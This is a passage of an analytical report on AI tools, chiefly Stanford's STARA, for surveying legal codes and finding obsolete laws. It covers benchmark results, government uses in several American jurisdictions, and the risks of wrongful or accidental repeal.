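Most of the methods described so far need a list of the relevant laws, which nobody had. British ministers set an expiry date for retained EU law before they knew how many such laws there were, and Congress has cut reports in batches since 1928 without a full count of them. Lawyers use the term "statutory survey" for a list of every provision that meets a stated description. Compiling one by hand requires reading the code. The United States Code contains about 33 million words, so one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read it once.

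In 1982 the Justice Department set out to count federal crimes. A team of government lawyers worked on the count for two years but could only guess that there were about 3,000, according to *What Is the Law?* by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues.

### Searching for words

Later attempts used computers. In 2019 researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, two American policy institutes, searched the federal code for phrases that usually signal a crime, such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and found 1,469 sections. This kind of search covers the whole code, but it finds only the wording the searcher thought of. Broader terms bring in irrelevant text. A search for "report" in Kentucky's code, for example, turns up a section under which the head of an office "shall report to the secretary", which only identifies the person's boss.

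Federal agencies tried similar tools on their regulations. Sharkey (2023) describes several of them in *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Department of Transportation built a dashboard that counts words such as "shall" and "must", measures sentence length and complexity, and shows when each rule last changed. Staff can use it to find long or old rules, but not to determine whether a rule still works.

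In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services looked for obsolete or overly burdensome rules using RegExplorer, a program from the consulting firm Deloitte that groups similar regulations and maps which ones cite each other. The department used some of the results in a 2020 regulation that corrected nearly 100 citations, along with misspellings and other small errors.

In a third pilot, a Dutch software company translated the federal rules on subsidies for portable oxygen equipment into a formal model of who must do what, so that a computer could compare the rules even where they used different words. The program found inconsistencies in how the rules defined eligible devices. Officials already knew about these and had chosen the subject to see whether the software would find them, so the pilot showed only that the method can work on a small area of law. Encoding knowledge by hand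 is also expensive. Sharkey mentions a project that encoded a chemistry textbook at $10,000 a page.

Sharkey points out that a wrong cross-reference has a correct answer, while a question such as "A regulation might be old, but is it obsolete?" may not. The Conference's recommendation of June 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), encourages agencies to consider using such tools to find typing errors, bad cross-references and rules that are "outmoded or redundant". It does not cover using them to choose which rules to change or eliminate, because the risks and benefits were "still unclear". The Conference put outmoded rules on the same list as typing errors, although by Sharkey's reasoning the question of whether a rule is outmoded may have no correct answer.

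### Precision and recall

Researchers judge a search by two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that meet the description, and recall is the share of items meeting the description that the search flags. Suppose a state code has 20,000 sections, and 200 of them require somebody to send a fax. Two programs search for these sections, and lawyers spend 15 minutes checking each flagged section.

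| Invented example | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Sections flagged | 250 | 120 |
| Rightly flagged | 190 | 114 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 6 |
| Fax rules missed | 10 | 86 |
| Precision | 190 ÷ 250 = 0.76 | 114 ÷ 120 = 0.95 |
| Recall | 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95 | 114 ÷ 200 = 0.57 |
| Hours to check the flagged sections | 62.5 | 30 |

Program B gives the lawyers fewer wrong flags but leaves 86 fax rules in the code. The lawyers spend 15 hours checking Program A's wrong flags. To find the ten rules that A missed, they would have to read the other 19,750 sections, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at three minutes each. When people will check the results anyway, missed provisions usually take longer to correct than wrong flags.

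Precision also depends on how rare the target is. Program A wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the sections that had nothing to do with faxes. If the code had only 20 fax rules and A made errors at the same rates, it would flag 19 of them along with about 60 irrelevant sections, lowering its precision to 0.24. A program that is precise in finding a common kind of provision may therefore be much less precise in finding a rare one.

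### How STARA works

RegLab, a research group at Stanford University, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to compile statutory surveys. STARA uses a language model to read provisions one at a time.

The program first splits the code into pieces. Sections, the usual unit for human readers, range from a few words to tens of thousands. STARA therefore breaks the text down to the smallest numbered unit, which in one immigration section lies eight levels deep. It then merges or divides these units into pieces of about 1,000 words. The researchers had found that the model lacked context with pieces under 100 words and became unreliable with pieces over 2,000.

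STARA also records where each piece sits in the code's hierarchy, because the meaning of a provision often depends on text elsewhere. For example, one section of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of chapter 41. The program determines the scope of those definitions and attaches them to every piece of the chapter that uses the terms.

One paragraph of the federal code, for example, consists of a phrase about "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" through a transfer of agencies to "the Corporation". The phrase has no main verb and doesn't mention a report. STARA adds the headings above the paragraph, the definition of the Corporation (a federal agency that finances development abroad) and the opening words of the sentence that the paragraph completes. These require the President to send congressional committees a reorganisation plan within 120 days of 5 October 2018,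 covering the items that follow. An ordinary retrieval system, which gives a language model the passages that seem closest to a question, supplied the neighbouring paragraphs but left out both the definition and the opening words.

To run a search, a user describes the provisions they want, gives examples if possible, and lists the details to extract, such as who must report and how often. A language model helps turn this into detailed written criteria. The user can then apply a keyword filter so the model has less text to read, which saves computing costs. The filter may exclude provisions with unusual wording, so users who want a complete search can switch it off.

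The language model then compares each remaining piece, with its added context, against the criteria. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each match, the user gets the citation, the model's reasons and the extracted details, and can mark results as right or wrong to improve the next search. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts STARA, which applies the same question to every provision and then collects the answers, with general research tools, which usually gather some relevant documents and summarise them.

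### Crimes, reports and city commissions

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists. They removed repealed provisions, checked by hand whether each apparent miss met the description, and then measured recall against the lists. To measure precision, they checked 50 random results from each search.

| Search | Already on earlier lists | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
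|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Federal sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| San Francisco boards and commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

The San Francisco search needed a long definition, since a "commission" could be a task force or a working group but not a committee made up only of another commission's members. STARA searched the city's code and 15,833 resolutions in 20 minutes, for $0.86 in computing. Two city employees each spent about two hours on part of the code, and one found 21 of the 35 known bodies while the other found 30. The researchers estimate that the whole job would take a person 8 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. The figure for STARA leaves out the time to set up the program and check its results, so the real saving is smaller, though probably still large.

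The precision scores are rough because the samples are small. A score of 0.98 means that 49 of the 50 sampled sections were right, which is statistically compatible with a true figure as low as 0.89. On the project's web page, Surani and colleagues give 0.96 for the same search in one table and 0.98 in another, a difference of one section.

The recall scores have a different weakness, because the lists used as answer keys were incomplete. The 2019 list of crimes came from a phrase search, and STARA normally uses a keyword filter too, so a crime whose wording both methods missed would not lower STARA's score. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The true recall is probably lower than 0.998, but nobody knows by how much.

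Counts are also too high when a program lists the same provision twice. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 federal crimes, but removing duplicates cut the total to 1,983. Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* still says the list has nearly 800 more provisions than an earlier list of federal crimes, although the corrected difference is 514. The same page warns users to check results against the statutes.

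The researchers also gave the crime search to three commercial tools in early 2025 and kept the best of three runs for each. Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest recall, at 0.144, followed by Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, a specialised legal product, at 0.072 and OpenAI's Deep Research at 0.044. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 sections that don't exist, more than half of everything it returned. The paper reports that STARA found 17 times as many provisions as the best rival, but its own counts of 1,983 and 282 make it seven times. AI agents have improved a lot since then, and one that writes and runs its own code could probably copy STARA's method. The comparison shows the value of checking every provision, but it is a poor guide to how well today's products perform.

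The researchers built STARA up in stages and found that most of its advantage in the crime search came from the added context. Extraction accuracy is the share of results in which the program got the offence, its severity and the penalty all correct.

| Version of the system | Precision | Recall | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the raw text | 0.58 | 0.990 | 0.28 |
| Adding detailed criteria and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 | 0.32 |
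| Adding the opening and closing words of split sentences | 0.96 | 0.984 | 0.70 |
| Adding headings, definitions and cross-references | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Even the simplest version found nearly all the known crimes, because provisions that punish something are easy to notice. But it struggled to distinguish crimes from civil fines and disciplinary measures. The full system still got some detail wrong in about a quarter of its results. A legislator could use its list to locate the crimes but would need to read each section before relying on the penalty shown.

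### Fifty state codes

Ho and colleagues used a reduced version of STARA to count reporting requirements in more than 500 million words of state law. They searched section by section and left out the context step, so the model did not get definitions, cross-references or parent provisions from elsewhere in the code. This probably reduced accuracy less than the staged test suggests, since a whole section usually contains its own opening words. But the accuracy scores from the federal searches can't be applied to the state scan.

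The keyword filter passed any section containing one of 16 word stems, such as "submit", "audit" or "evaluat". The model then selected provisions that required someone in the state's executive branch to send a substantial written report to a state legislative or executive body or to the public. These criteria excluded an Iowa rule that school districts report on reading lessons, because the districts are local bodies. They also excluded a North Carolina rule that a sheriff must report a sale to the clerk of a court. The scan identified 41,925 provisions that may require 47,305 reports.

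California's official database of agency reports offered the best check on recall. After removing reports that were missing from the 2024 code or outside the criteria, the researchers had 1,831 that the scan should have found. The filter missed 27 and the model rejected 115, which gives a recall of 92.2%. Many of the 115 rejections depended on what counts as a report, so treating them all as errors may understate the tool's recall.

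The researchers also tried a wider search, with more keywords and a looser definition. Recall rose to 97.1%, but the number of potential reports in California grew from about 3,800 to more than 14,000. At five minutes each, checking the extra results would take around 850 hours. Many were routine exchanges of information, which agency staff had already complained about having to review. The researchers kept the narrower search.

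The researchers couldn't measure the scan's precision against California's database because the database was incomplete, so they read 200 random provisions from five other states. The scan had flagged 15 of them, one wrongly, and had rejected one that arguably belonged on the list. The sample is too small to support a precision score.

A search also misses any law outside the text it covers. Pennsylvania's Public School Code of 1949 is binding law, but the state has never fully moved it into its consolidated statutes. North Carolina's agencies treat some lapsed session laws as binding. The researchers added what they could of Pennsylvania's uncodified law, but this text is less organised and the search may work less well on it.

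### LaborBench and the government's own mistakes

The federal Department of Labor publishes a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws every year, which takes its lawyers more than six months. Hariri and Ho turned it into a test called LaborBench in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025). Each question asks whether a particular state has a particular rule, such as one that lets it deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits.

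*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and the fifty-state survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant American legal databases, on 1,647 of these questions. The F1 score in the table is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either one is low.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
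| STARA after corrections | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 92% |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 83% |
| Best general model in the 2025 test | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 66% |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 64% |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 58% |
| Answering yes every time | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |

The corrections came from the 181 cases in which STARA answered yes and the government's comparison implied no. The researchers read the statutes and found STARA was right in 135 of these cases. For example, the government lawyers had recorded that California waives repayment of overpaid benefits only in cases of financial hardship. The statute also allows a waiver when repayment would be unfair to someone who was not at fault, or when the employer induced the overpayment. Michigan had nine such omissions in 31 questions. The experts, who compile the same survey every year, had therefore missed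 at least 135 provisions, about one for every twelve questions.

STARA's corrected score is not directly comparable with the commercial tools' uncorrected scores. The researchers checked all of STARA's apparent false alarms but had no time to do the same for Westlaw AI, which had 596. Crediting Westlaw AI with the 135 confirmed provisions would raise its accuracy by at most eight percentage points, to about 66%, and the gain for Lexis+ AI would be at most four points. STARA would still be well ahead. The researchers did not recheck cases in which STARA and the government lawyers both answered no, so even the corrected answers may contain omissions. Ho co-wrote both the STARA paper and this test, so an independent evaluation would be more persuasive.

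The paper gives two F1 scores for the baseline that answers yes every time, 73% in the text and 0.67 in the results table. Both seem too high, judging by the error counts. Westlaw AI gave 596 wrong yes answers at a precision of 0.50, so it must have given about 596 right ones. Its recall was 0.91, which implies that the correct answer was yes for about 655 questions, or 40% of the total. The baseline would then score about 0.57. The claim that both commercial tools did worse than this baseline holds for Lexis+ AI but is doubtful for Westlaw AI.

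The commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters of instructions, tended to answer yes whenever it found a related law. For example, it treated statutes about deducting child support as if they covered food stamps. Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant provisions, and 12 of 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

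STARA's misses were more concentrated. It wrongly answered "no" 69 times, and 24 of those errors came from two questions on which the states' wording varies widely, so the keyword filter had probably removed the relevant provisions. In some other cases the rule was in a regulation, and STARA searched only statutes.

### Finding a provision and judging that it is obsolete

All these tests measure how well a program finds provisions that match a description, not whether it can tell that a provision is obsolete, which some of the errors suggest is a separate skill.

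Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA reported it as the state's current method, and made the same mistake with an Indiana formula for claims filed before July 2012. Many of the 44 answers that the researchers classed as reasoning errors were of this type. The instructions did not specify whether expired provisions counted, and the end dates are in the text, so clearer instructions would probably prevent most of these mistakes. Expired provisions that include an end date should be among the easiest obsolete laws for AI to identify.

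In their state scan, Ho and colleagues used a language model to label each required report as active or not, based on its schedule and any end date. The model processed one section at a time, so it would miss a repeal made in another section. It also had no information about events outside the code, such as court rulings. New York's code still requires a yearly report on the enforcement of laws against "subversive" teachers, although the Supreme Court held in 1967 that the requirement was unconstitutional.

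In other cases the missing fact is administrative. Federal law requires the Federal Reserve to report each year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government stopped making the coins for circulation in 2012, and the Federal Reserve has been asking Congress to drop the report ever since. A program that reads only the code can list this requirement but can't detect that it is pointless. An AI agent with internet access could, because the Federal Reserve explains why in its reports.

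Some facts may be known only to the officials concerned, as the British Law Commissions found with old loans. In Maryland, an agency told the researchers that a reimbursement programme for heating oil tanks had closed, which made its reporting requirement unnecessary. Using a list from STARA, staff at four Maryland agencies chose nearly 20% of their reports for removal or merger. Other governments have since based proposed cuts on similar lists.

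The hardest cases are rules that still bind people and whose facts are well known. A user could ask STARA for every provision that reduces legal protection after a fixed number of days, and the search would very likely return the 180-day rule for stored email. But the user would first have to suspect that time limits were a problem. The search would also return many time limits that work well, and someone would have to decide which ones no longer make sense. If only a few were obsolete, most of the list would be irrelevant, as in the example of the rare fax rules.

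Tests published in 2026 come closer to this question. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about acts that replace earlier ones without saying so and legal instruments that are formally no longer part of EU law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models know which version of a statute a passage comes from and when each version applies. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) studies models that rely on replaced provisions because the law was amended after their training ended. STARA avoids this last problem by reading the code itself, as long as its copy is current. But all three tests concern provisions that another law has displaced. The email rule and the $1 coin report would both count as valid law, because no later statute has replaced them.

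A direct test would need a set of provisions that people had already investigated and sorted. Japan has something like this, because its officials examined 12,205 provisions that seemed to require paper or physical presence and decided that 4,043 needed no change. Researchers could withhold those decisions from a model and measure how often it reached the same ones. However, some of the decisions reflect policy, and the published results may be in a recent model's training data.

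Britain's list of 587 EU laws to revoke could be used for a smaller test, because ministers later found that four of the laws were not obsolete. A model that flagged all four, and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, would have given officials 33 laws to recheck before the deadline.

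## What governments have done with AI review

An AI search of a legal code produces a list, but someone with the authority to change the law still has to act on it. An agency can usually amend its own regulations, but changing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, and changing a city ordinance takes a vote of the city's governing board. The table shows the furthest step each American government has documented.

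| Government | What the AI searched | Who can change it | Furthest documented step |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City codes and resolutions | The Board of Supervisors, or voters for some parts | The board passed a bill in July 2026 |
| California | Statutes | The legislature | Agencies are turning some reports into online dashboards |
| Maryland | Statutes | The legislature | Four agencies have recommended cuts |
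| New York | 18 million words of state law | The legislature for statutes, agencies for regulations | The governor is advancing 75 changes to regulations |
| Virginia | Regulations and guidance | Agencies | The governor ordered a pilot in July 2025 |
| Ohio | Regulations | Agencies | Agencies have removed text |

### San Francisco's reporting duties

San Francisco has made more progress than the other governments on rules that need a vote to change. In 2025, the Stanford tool STARA searched nearly 16 million words of the city's codes and resolutions for every requirement to write a report. It found 528, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The city had about 177 such requirements in 2000.

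The City Attorney's Office then asked departments which reports they had stopped producing, could merge with others or no longer found useful. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) quotes the city attorney, David Chiu, as saying that without the tool "it's likely a project we would never have undertaken". Daniel Ho, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Daily Journal that the city appeared to be the first in California to use such a tool to shape legislation (*San Francisco uses AI to streamline municipal codes*, 2025).

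Of the 528 duties, 488 were open to amendment. The other 40 were in the city's charter or in measures that voters had approved, or the city had recently removed them or was already revising them. In June 2025 Chiu proposed deleting 140 duties and modifying 34, for example by making a report less frequent or combining it with another. One of the 140 required a report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, even though the city had already removed all the racks.

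The 140 deletions and 34 modifications total 174, which is 36% of the 488 amendable duties and 33% of all 528. The Daily Journal's summary mistakenly describes all 174 as reports for deletion. San Francisco Public Press reported after the final vote that some 140 reports, about a third of the total, would be cut, but 140 is only 29% of the amendable duties. A third is roughly right for deletions and modifications together. All these numbers come from the June 2025 proposal. The supervisors restored several reports before passing the bill, so the enacted total is probably a little lower.

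### Thirteen months and 362 pages

The bill reached the board on 2 June 2025. SF Quorum, an unofficial tracker of city legislation, lists a revised version in late July and then no action for more than nine months, between 7 August 2025 and 22 May 2026. A committee took the bill up in June 2026. The board approved it by seven votes to four on 14 July and gave final approval a week later, more than thirteen months after receiving it.

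Once the board took up the bill, its length caused much of the trouble. The first version ran to 351 pages and the last to 362. Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, told a committee that she could not review and accurately summarise such a dense proposal in two days. She said she would send overly complex bills back to the City Attorney's Office, which could split them into "bite-sized ordinances". The board's president, Rafael Mandelman, postponed a vote planned for 30 June. According to Mission Local (2026), Supervisor Myrna Melgar relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to understand what the bill changed. Melgar agreed with the substance but voted no because she objected to combining so many changes, some of them policy decisions, in one bill.

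Her objection has some merit. Deleting a report on newspaper racks that no longer exist is only tidying up, but the same ordinance cut the city's audit of its surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder opposed on civil liberties grounds. It also replaced quarterly figures on building, health, fire and planning violations with annual ones. A search for reporting duties finds all of these, and the city relied on its departments to judge which were still useful. Departments know best which reports are useless, but they also have a reason to drop a report that takes time or embarrasses them.

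The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that on 14 July the supervisors reversed some of these cuts. They restored twice-yearly reports on sexual harassment complaints, a report on the representation of women, and reporting by the Office of Small Business, but left in the cut to the surveillance audits.

Two other amendments were needed because other ordinances had changed parts of the code that the bill set out to amend, a problem the delay had probably made worse. One ordinance had already ended the equal pay reports, so the supervisors removed that section from the bill. Another had revised the Transportation Code, so the drafters had to amend a different section from the one they had chosen. Search results are accurate only for the version of the code that the tool searched, so if a year passes before the vote, somebody has to check the list again.

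Mandelman argued that staff were writing reports that often went unread, and there is some evidence for this. According to Ho and colleagues, the Planning Department's April 2023 housing report overstated evictions by about 1,600 units, a 40% error, and nobody noticed. Chiu, a former state legislator, told them that ordering a report can be a strategy for members who lack the votes for a substantive law. When those members leave office, there may be nobody left who wants the report.

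The city also used STARA to list its boards and commissions, for a task force that voters had created in November 2024 to recommend mergers and closures. Many of these bodies are in the charter, which only voters can amend. On 14 July 2026 the supervisors voted nine to two to put a charter amendment on the November ballot. It would abolish or merge some bodies and move others into ordinary city law, where the supervisors could change them without a public vote. It would also reconvene the task force every ten years to review the city's structure again.

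### Surveys and dashboards in California and Maryland

Ho and colleagues scanned the fifty state codes and found 47,305 possible reporting duties. Nearly all are in statutes, so a governor cannot simply cancel them. The researchers worked with officials in California and Maryland to find out which were worth keeping. By July 2026 this work had produced surveys and dashboards, but the researchers reported no repeals.

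Ho and colleagues estimate that about 30% of California's recurring reports may never have been filed. They treated a filing date in the state's official database as evidence that an agency had complied, and looked for recurring reports that had none. The estimate would be too high if agencies finished reports without sending them to the office that keeps the database, which they could have done. The database also omits some duties. In December 2024, the news site CalMatters found that 84% of the reports due so far that year were missing. The two figures are compatible because CalMatters counted reports missing in a single year, while Ho and colleagues counted duties that an agency had apparently never met.

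California's Government Operations Agency also estimated that its reports cost between $102 and $871,700 each per year. The most expensive, a strategic plan for information technology, took 3,500 staff hours, but people downloaded it more than 31,000 times in eight months. A report on jet fuel tax costs $2,251 a quarter and gets five downloads a year, or about $1,800 per download, compared with at most $28 for the strategic plan. A legislature that looked only at total cost would cut the strategic plan, even though it is used far more. Download counts are also a crude measure, since one reader in the right office may matter more than a thousand casual ones. Reading the statutes would not have revealed the costs or the download counts.

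California responded with a programme called SMART, which helps agencies replace paper reports with online dashboards and supply data automatically. This can save work without a legislative vote, but agencies may still be legally required to write the reports. Ho and colleagues recommend that legislatures let agencies drop a written report once a dashboard exists.

The Maryland agencies that marked nearly 20% of their reports for removal or merger also gave reasons. One official said that the state's reporting on Chesapeake Bay repeated what a federal programme already published. Others defended their reports, including a forestry report that makes the state eligible for certain federal money. A program given only Maryland's code could easily misclassify that report as routine paperwork, and deleting it might cost the state far more than writing it.

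Legislators would probably not miss most of the marked reports. Maryland's catalogue for the 2023 fiscal year lists 1,503 reports totaling 41,871 pages. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading them all would take 3.5 to 14 weeks of full-time work, and the legislative session lasts 13 weeks. Even the upper estimate assumes a fast reader, at about 375 words a minute. Maryland law also requires agencies to deliver five printed copies of every report to the legislature. Japan's officials would have flagged that rule, but a search for reporting duties treats it as a filing detail.

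The agencies' recommendations are only advice until the legislature acts on them. In San Francisco, one office organised the review, drafted the bill and sent it to a single chamber. A Maryland bill has to pass two chambers and go to the governor, and its sponsors would have to defend each deletion against anyone who still uses the report.

### New York's regulatory reset

On 8 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 61, which mostly avoids the legislature by telling state agencies to review their own regulations and procedures. They must look for rules that require people to send documents by mail or fax, supply several printed copies, pay by cheque or sign in ink, according to Orrick's *New York governor directs agencies to review outdated regulations* (2026). They must also look for unnecessary notarisation and for hearings that people could attend remotely.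 This closely resembles Japan's search for analogue rules, except that Japan's officials published a count of the provisions and of how many they had dealt with.

Accounts of what the AI contributed differ. PoliticsNY's *Hochul announces ‘regulatory reset’ aimed at reviewing state regulations* (2026) reported that the Stanford tool had identified thousands of regulations for review. In Stanford Law School's *Cutting Red Tape* (2026), Ho says that New York used his lab's methods to sift through 18 million words. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), Zoe Jacobs, the governor's director of regulatory reform, called the tool "instrumental" and said it had turned legal text into datasets that agency staff could use to review mandated reports. According to the same article, the lab's system also looks for commissions and fees. So the AI probably found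 reporting requirements and some commissions and fees, while agencies have to find most of the fax and signature rules themselves.

Many reporting duties are in statutes. An executive order can tell an agency to identify a pointless statutory report, but only the legislature can repeal the duty to write it. For example, the governor's order cannot remove New York's defunct report on "subversive" teachers.

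On 21 October, less than four months after the order, Hochul published a list of 75 regulatory changes she was advancing (Clark, 2026, *Hochul's list of 75 regs ripe for revision*). The rules due to be removed include some about the Y2K computer bug and others about women in the workforce (King, 2026, *New York trying to purge some outdated regulations*). By late November the administration was citing more than 120 actions in fields including child care, health care, business reporting and professional licensing.

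An action may be smaller than a change to a regulation, so the rise from 75 to more than 120 may not mean that agencies changed another 45 rules. It is also unclear how many of the changes began with the AI search. Hochul published the October list during her re-election campaign, when a long list was useful to her. State Senator Tom O'Mara wants her to keep going now that the election is over and says earlier efforts fell short, according to *O'Mara presses Hochul to keep cutting red tape after election* (2026).

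### Regulations in Virginia and Ohio

Virginia did most of its cutting before it used AI. In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin set agencies a target of reducing regulation by 25%. By July 2025 they had streamlined 26.8% of their regulatory requirements and removed 47.9% of the words in their guidance documents, according to *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). "Streamlined" may cover requirements that agencies rewrote as well as those they repealed. Youngkin then ordered an AI review, which should not be credited with these earlier cuts.

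The review began as a $150,000 pilot with Vulcan Technologies, which employs one of the economists behind the large estimate for sunset laws. Officials wanted the tool to scan every regulation and guidance document for conflicts with the statute, repetition of other rules and unnecessary words. They hoped it would help the few agencies that had not yet met the 25% target.

Checking regulations against statutes is the most promising of these tasks for finding obsolete law. If a legislature amends a statute and the agency doesn't update its regulation, a program can compare the two available texts. But the comparison treats the statute as correct, so if an agency has stretched a regulation to cover a technology that an old statute never mentioned, the tool may flag the regulation even though the statute needs updating. Such a finding has exposed agencies to much more legal risk since *Loper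 Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

Youngkin left office in January 2026. A governor can start this kind of review by executive order, without a vote, and the next governor can end it the same way, so it may stop before agencies have acted on its findings.

Ohio began earlier, in 2020, when the office of Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, started using an AI tool to search the state's administrative code. The state later reported removing 2.2 million words and forecast that this would save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work by 2033, whereas San Francisco's announcement gave no dollar figure for savings. Ohio's forecast came from the government that ran the programme, so it deserves the same caution as Texas's figures for its sunset reviews. The number of words is also a poor guide to the burden of a rule. Deleting pages that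 repeat a federal regulation may save nobody any work, while a single line that requires an original signature can make thousands of people go to the post office.

As a US senator, Husted then proposed a similar review for the federal government. The House bill is H.R. 7226, the Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act. It concerns regulations, so the review would not cover the 180-day email rule or the requirements for the thousands of reports that Congress demands, which are in statutes.

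Governments outside the United States have announced more AI review than they have documented. The United Arab Emirates said in April 2025 that a new office would use AI to draft laws and review existing ones, and it expected lawmaking to become 70% faster. That figure is a target for speed and gives little indication of whether the review removes the right laws. Japan's spreadsheet tool for local governments is more modest and better documented.

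### Which step causes the delay

Searching used to be one of the slowest steps, but for statutes and ordinances it no longer is. San Francisco's search for its commissions took 20 minutes of computing, while its bill on reports spent more than thirteen months with the board. Delays also follow searches done by hand. The Law Commissions prepared a repeal bill that way in 2015, and the British government has still not introduced it.

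For regulations, the slow step is more often the agency's review. New York's agencies had 75 changes ready in about fifteen weeks, while Virginia's took three years to reach 26.8%. Agencies still have to decide what each rule is for, write the replacement and consider comments. AI may help with drafting, but the agency also has to want the change, and a governor's target or deadline seems to matter at least as much as AI.

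Legislatures also keep adding duties. California enacted more than 350 reporting requirements in 2024 alone, twice as many as San Francisco proposed to change after its review. Congress once eliminated or merged 131 reports and then added 575. Legislators seldom see what a new report will cost. When Maryland passed a water quality law in 1998 that required yearly reports on farmland, the bill's official cost estimate left out how the agriculture department would produce them.

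Ho and colleagues have drafted a model law under which every new reporting duty would expire after a set period, such as five years, unless the legislature chose otherwise. A duty would also end automatically when the programme it concerned closed. Legislative staff would estimate how many employees each proposed report would need. Automatic expiry suits reports better than most laws, because losing a report for a few months rarely removes anyone's rights. But a legislature would still need to renew reports like Maryland's forestry plan on time, which would require an accurate list of them.

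## How AI review could fix errors in place

If an AI tool wrongly marks a useful provision as obsolete, the mistake leads to repeal only if a reviewer accepts the flag, a drafter puts the provision in a repeal bill, and legislators pass the bill without noticing. Any of them could catch the error, but they may each assume that someone else has checked.

Long bills make it harder for legislators to catch errors in their final review. Using an AI model to understand a long bill, as a San Francisco supervisor did, is sensible, but if the model resembles the one that wrongly flagged a provision, it may repeat the mistake when it explains the repeal.

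After a repeal takes effect, courts will rarely undo it. In *Independent Insurance Agents of America, Inc. v. Clarke* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that legislatures have generally corrected accidental repeals themselves. New York changed its trust law and inadvertently exempted some trusts from tax. Congress inadvertently repealed a ban on possessing drugs aboard American ships at sea. Each legislature had to pass another statute to fix the mistake. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could not use the new ban to punish people for what they did during the gap.

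How long a wrong repeal lasts depends largely on whom it hurts. Large employers got Virginia's accidental repeal corrected within two weeks. A few dozen people who lose a right of appeal may not find out until they need it, and then they have to compete for scarce committee time to get it restored.

Users' verdicts on STARA's results shape its next search, so an official who accepts a bad flag also makes the tool more likely to flag similar provisions.

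### Laws missing from the official list

A search can also make the opposite error and miss a provision. If officials use the results only to choose what to repeal, the missed provision stays in force. The omission is dangerous when they treat the results as a complete list. Under a keep list, such as the one Britain first planned for EU law, a missed law would lapse. Even without a keep list, people may stop using a law they can't find.

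Official compilations already carry this kind of authority. American courts presume that the current United States Code states the law correctly unless someone shows otherwise from the Statutes at Large, the official collection of acts as Congress passed them. Interest in official lists is also growing, and Stanford RegLab points to the Count the Crimes to Cut Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill in Congress. A list of federal crimes made with AI would be very useful, but lawyers might come to treat it as complete even though nobody would know how many crimes the search missed.

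### The banking law that left the Code

National banks generally could not sell insurance, but on 7 September 1916 Congress amended section 13 of the Federal Reserve Act to make an exception for banks in towns of up to 5,000 people. The middle of section 13 contained the text of a different law, section 5202 of the Revised Statutes, which limited how much a national bank could owe. The printed act opened quotation marks at the start of that text but closed them three paragraphs too late. Read literally, the punctuation put the insurance exception in section 5202.

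On 5 April 1918 Congress rewrote section 5202 in an act on financing the war and left out the three extra paragraphs. By a traditional rule, when a legislature amends a section "to read as follows", it repeals whatever it leaves out. Whether the insurance exception survived therefore depended on whether a pair of quotation marks had made it part of section 5202.

Officials and courts disagreed about this for decades. The Code first appeared in 1926, and its early editions included the exception as section 92 of title 12. In 1952 the compilers replaced it with the word "omitted" and a note about the 1918 act.

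| Date | Who | Treated section 92 as |
|---|---|---|
| 1926–1946 | Compilers of four editions of the Code | In force |
| 1952 | Compilers of the Code | Repealed in 1918 |
| 1958 | The banking regulator, the Federal Reserve Board, the Library of Congress's research service and a House committee's lawyer | In force |
| 1965 | Staff of a House subcommittee | Repealed |
| 1982 | Congress, which amended it | In force |
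| February 1992 | The D.C. Circuit | Repealed |
| June 1993 | The Supreme Court | In force |

In 1986 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, ruled that a bank in a small town could sell insurance to customers anywhere, and insurance agents sued. The appeals judges noticed that section 92 was missing from the Code and asked whether it was still law. Both sides said it was. The court nevertheless ruled, over one judge's dissent, that Congress had repealed it, and that neither the Comptroller's long practice nor Congress's later amendment could bring it back. About 100 small-town banks were selling insurance at the time.

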